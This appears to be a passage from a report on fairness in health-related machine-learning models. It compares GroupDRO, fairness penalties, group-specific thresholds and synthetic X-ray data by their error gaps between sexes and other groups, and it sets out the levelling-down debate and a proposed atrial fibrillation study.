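A developer who applied GroupDRO by sex would not target any of these differences. But the differences result partly from how the algorithm formed the clusters, which was by using the model's own predictions. In one cluster the model flagged almost every image, which guarantees high sensitivity and low specificity. In pulse data, the equivalent groups might be people with loose straps or irregular heartbeats.

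Researchers could test how much training alone can do by raising men's share of the total training weight from 0% to 100% in steps and measuring the errors on both the people used for training and new people. If men's error fell only on the training people, the model would be memorising, and the developer would need more men or better recordings because further weighting would not help. If men's error stayed high even on the training people, a larger model or a better training procedure might still close the gap.

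### Whether a fix carries over to new people and devices

A developer usually chooses a method using one dataset, then releases the model to people outside it. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with GroupDRO in Panchumarthi and colleagues' six transfers between datasets. The published figures are medians, so a gap can differ slightly from the difference between the published errors.

| Trained on → tested on | Women, ordinary | Women, GroupDRO | Men, ordinary | Men, GroupDRO | Gap, ordinary | Gap, GroupDRO |
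|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaLiA → BUT-PPG | 17.90 | 15.15 | 20.64 | 15.81 | 2.36 | 0.68 |
| DaLiA → MIMIC | 24.99 | 22.91 | 24.32 | 21.71 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| BUT-PPG → DaLiA | 14.42 | 14.92 | 21.41 | 22.04 | 6.99 | 7.12 |
| BUT-PPG → MIMIC | 25.06 | 20.86 | 24.21 | 18.96 | 0.85 | 1.90 |
| MIMIC → BUT-PPG | 21.10 | 37.86 | 16.17 | 36.14 | 4.93 | 2.03 |
| MIMIC → DaLiA | 31.86 | 38.79 | 38.61 | 46.12 | 6.75 | 7.33 |

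GroupDRO made errors almost equal for the two sexes within BUT-PPG, but the same training left a gap of 7.12 beats per minute on DaLiA, slightly larger than with ordinary fine-tuning. Its best result was in transfer from DaLiA to BUT-PPG, where errors fell for both sexes and the gap narrowed from 2.36 to 0.68 beats per minute, though the confidence intervals for both gaps include zero.

The size of the gap can be misleading, because it can grow even when error falls for both sexes. When models trained on BUT-PPG were tested on MIMIC, GroupDRO reduced women's error by 4.20 and men's by 5.25, and the gap more than doubled. GroupDRO had given men more weight in training because their error was larger on BUT-PPG. Women had the larger error on MIMIC, so the method gave more help to the sex that was already better served. Kataria and colleagues also found that the direction of the gap varied by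 test dataset, so a method that favours the worse-served sex in training may often favour the better-served one in use.

GroupDRO more than halved the gap in transfer from MIMIC to BUT-PPG, but errors of 36 to 38 beats per minute make the model useless for both sexes. Adversarial debiasing also narrowed the gap only when the test data came from BUT-PPG, and widened it in the other four transfers. Panchumarthi and colleagues recommend GroupDRO for clinical settings, but it widened the gap in both transfers to MIMIC, their clinical dataset.

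Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation*, tested a fix on new people without changing the device. Their model estimates how attentive students are, on a scale from 1 to 5, from face images and smartwatch readings. They added the gap itself to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ(highest group MAE − lowest group MAE).

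The researchers trained on data from 39 of the 57 students, chose λ using nine others (the validation data), and tested the final model on the remaining nine. They calculated an error for each student before averaging by group, so students with more recordings did not carry more weight in the group average.

| Groups | Data | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Validation | 0.020 | 0.005 |
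| Women and men | Test | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Four age groups | Validation | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| Four age groups | Test | 0.126 | 0.150 |

Both gaps shrank in the validation data and grew in the test data. The researchers then repeated the experiment with ten different divisions of the students. The penalty narrowed the age gap in nine of the ten validation sets but in only two of the ten test sets. It narrowed the gender gap in six validation sets and three test sets.

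Because λ was chosen for how well it worked on nine students, some of the apparent success is due to chance. The main test set included only three men and one person from the oldest age group, so the study cannot show that the penalty would fail in a large population. It also provides limited evidence about watches, because a model using only watch readings did no better than always predicting the average attention score. But it does give clear reason not to accept a narrower validation gap as proof. The later version of Yang and colleagues' X-ray study gives similar reason for caution about moving a corrected model to another hospital.

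Some adjustments do last when little else changes. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models and overall thresholds unchanged to the 2023 survey. Sensitivity was 85.5% to 86.2%, which met their target of at least 85%. But the questions, country and recruitment method were almost the same in both years. The results also combine all respondents, so they do not show whether separate thresholds for women and men would also have kept the sex gap closed.

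A convincing test would choose the method and its strength in advance, then measure each sex's error on new people wearing two devices at once. If the method worked on one device and failed on the other, the device would be the cause, because the people and their activities would be the same. If the method's effect on error varied between people with a standard deviation of 3 beats per minute, 70 women and 70 men, far more than DaLiA's 15 participants, would be enough to measure the change in the gap to within about ±1 beat per minute.

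### Whether equal performance is the right aim

One argument for requiring equal performance is that a company whose watch works well for most customers otherwise has little commercial reason to improve it for the rest. Equal performance also matters when people compete for something scarce. If a clinic has 100 places and a model detects illness better in men, men will take places that equally ill women needed.

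The opposing view is that each group should have the most accurate readings attainable, because accuracy is not scarce. Making readings less accurate for women does not improve them for men. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to levelling down, in which a developer makes the better-served group worse off even though helping others does not require it.

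They use cancer screening as an example, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 cancers in group A and 70 of 100 in group B. The developer lowers the threshold for group B, which raises the number found to 80 but causes more unnecessary scans. Lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. To make the groups equal, the developer could raise the threshold for group A until the model finds only 80 cancers there too. Ten more people in group A would go undiagnosed, and nobody in group B would benefit.

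Standard fairness software tends to equalize sensitivity by raising it in the worse-served group and lowering it in the better-served group. This happens because the software searches for the most accurate model with equal sensitivity across groups. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and some of those predictions are for people in the better-served group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. In place of equal sensitivity, the developer requires

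sensitivity of group g ≥ r, for every group g.

When every group's sensitivity must reach a minimum, r, lowering one group's sensitivity never helps to meet the requirement. The idea was demonstrated on census income data by raising women's rate of positive decisions to match men's without reducing men's. Such a model is usually less accurate overall than one that equalises by levelling down. Someone also has to choose r and set a limit on false alarms, because a model can reach any minimum sensitivity by flagging everyone.

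Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. A developer could lower performance for the larger group so that a company can't sell the model until it works for everyone. This is a temporary step towards a better model, whereas automatic fairness methods lower performance without a plan to improve the model afterwards.

Group-specific thresholds show how different people can end up worse off. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared one threshold for everyone with separate thresholds by sex, race or age. All figures below are percentages or percentage points.

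| Groups | Sensitivity gap, one threshold | Sensitivity gap, separate | Specificity, one threshold | Specificity, separate | PPV gap, one threshold | PPV gap, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 12.8 | 1.3 | 67.9 | 66.3 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Race or ethnicity | 24.3 | 8.2 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Age | 59.7 | 7.3 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 2.4 | 15.0 |

With one threshold, the model found 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Separate thresholds were set to bring both sexes to the overall level of about 85%. That meant detecting roughly 10 more of every 100 women who had had a heart attack, with more false alarms among women, and missing roughly 4 more of every 100 such men. The developer could have avoided the extra missed cases in men by changing only the women's threshold, but reaching 89% for women would have caused still more false alarms among them.

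The trade-off was much worse for age. Closing most of that gap added 12.5 false alarms for every 100 people who had never had a heart attack. Younger adults probably received most of them, since heart attacks are rare in that group and a model needs a very low threshold to find the few cases. The gap in PPV, the share of flagged people who have the condition, also grew from 2.4 points to 15, so the same warning would be much less reliable at some ages than at others. Separate thresholds also require the developer to know each user's group.

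Synthetic data may improve accuracy for one group without reducing it for another. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, trained an image generator on about 68,000 chest X-rays with their reports and the patients' age, sex and race. For each report they requested eight images, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Each disease was therefore about equally common in every synthetic group, so using sex or race as a shortcut would no longer help a model predict disease. Other models checked whether each image matched the requested traits, and 565,154 images passed.

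The researchers pretrained a disease classifier on these images and fine-tuned it on real ones. Across five collections, its AUROC was on average 6.5% higher than that of a classifier trained without synthetic X-rays, and the gap in missed illness between the best-served and worst-served groups was on average 19.3% smaller. Ranking improved in almost every group, and no group's performance fell as another's rose the way women's did with GroupDRO on BUT-PPG.

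Large gaps remained. In the Boston collection, rates of missed illness differed by 52 percentage points between the best and worst groups by sex and age, down from 61. The AUROC gap by sex and race stayed at 0.149 in that collection, and the AUROC gap by sex and age grew from 0.295 to 0.315 in a Spanish collection.

None of the training strategies used a synthetic set of the same size with the original demographic mix, so the benefit may come from having more images rather than from balance. The generator also produced 97,903 images of Asian patients after training on only 2,452 real ones, so it could add little variety that the real images lacked. Requiring another model to recognise the patient's race may also have favoured images with exaggerated racial features.

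Researchers can establish whether improving accuracy for one group requires reducing it for another, although no experiment can determine how much equality is worth. They would record each available model's error for women and for men, and reject any model if another was at least as accurate for both and more accurate for one. This test rules out GroupDRO within MIMIC and DaLiA, where ordinary fine-tuning had lower errors for both sexes.

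On BUT-PPG, the case for using GroupDRO for everyone depends on whether the developer can use two models. An app that knows the user's sex could use the ordinary model for women and the GroupDRO model for men, giving errors of 8.40 for women and 10.96 for men. Using GroupDRO for everyone narrows the gap from 2.56 to 0.18, but it does so by raising the error for women to 10.79, while the error for men stays the same. Anyone who prefers this option must value equality for its own sake or expect it to bring some benefit beyond these readings.

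### An experiment to separate the five explanations

A single study could test all five explanations for a residual gap by changing one condition at a time. Atrial fibrillation would be a suitable target because a watch can screen for it and an ECG can confirm it. Researchers would recruit women and men to wear an ordinary watch, a second watch with a stronger light source and a chest ECG patch for two weeks. They would set aside a test group and train a first model on 400 women and 400 men, using data from the ordinary watch and diagnoses from medical records. They would then make each change below separately, keeping the pretrained model and the number of windows per person the same.

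| Condition | Change | Explanation supported if the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Add new women in steps, up to 1,600, and keep the men's data fixed | Too little data |
| Signal quality | Train and test with the second watch | Weaker signals |
| Label checking | Have cardiologists diagnose everyone from the ECG patch without seeing the records, and use their labels for testing, then for training too | Biased labels |
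| Case mix in training | Weight the data so that the disease is equally common in women and men of the same age | Demographic shortcuts |
| Case mix in testing | Compare women and men of similar age, activity and other illnesses | Real differences between groups |

After every change, the researchers would need to compare the results for each sex as well as the gap between them. Fixing one cause may also have no visible effect until another is fixed. For example, adding women to the training data might help only once the signal is clear enough to learn from. The researchers should therefore train a final model with all the changes, then undo them one at a time to see which reversals bring the gap back. They would also have to repeat the study with a different pretrained model, in case the gap came from pretraining.

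The researchers could also train a heart-rate model on the same recordings, since missed diagnoses cannot affect heart-rate labels. If relabelling closed the gap for atrial fibrillation but the heart-rate gap remained, the two gaps would have different causes and need different remedies.

The main obstacle is finding enough people with the disease. If sensitivity is about 80%, measuring a sex gap to within ±10 percentage points requires about 123 women and 123 men with atrial fibrillation in the test group alone. If 5% of participants had it, the researchers would need to test almost 2,500 people of each sex. They could recruit many of the patients through heart clinics, but would then have to weight the results to match the people who will use the watch.
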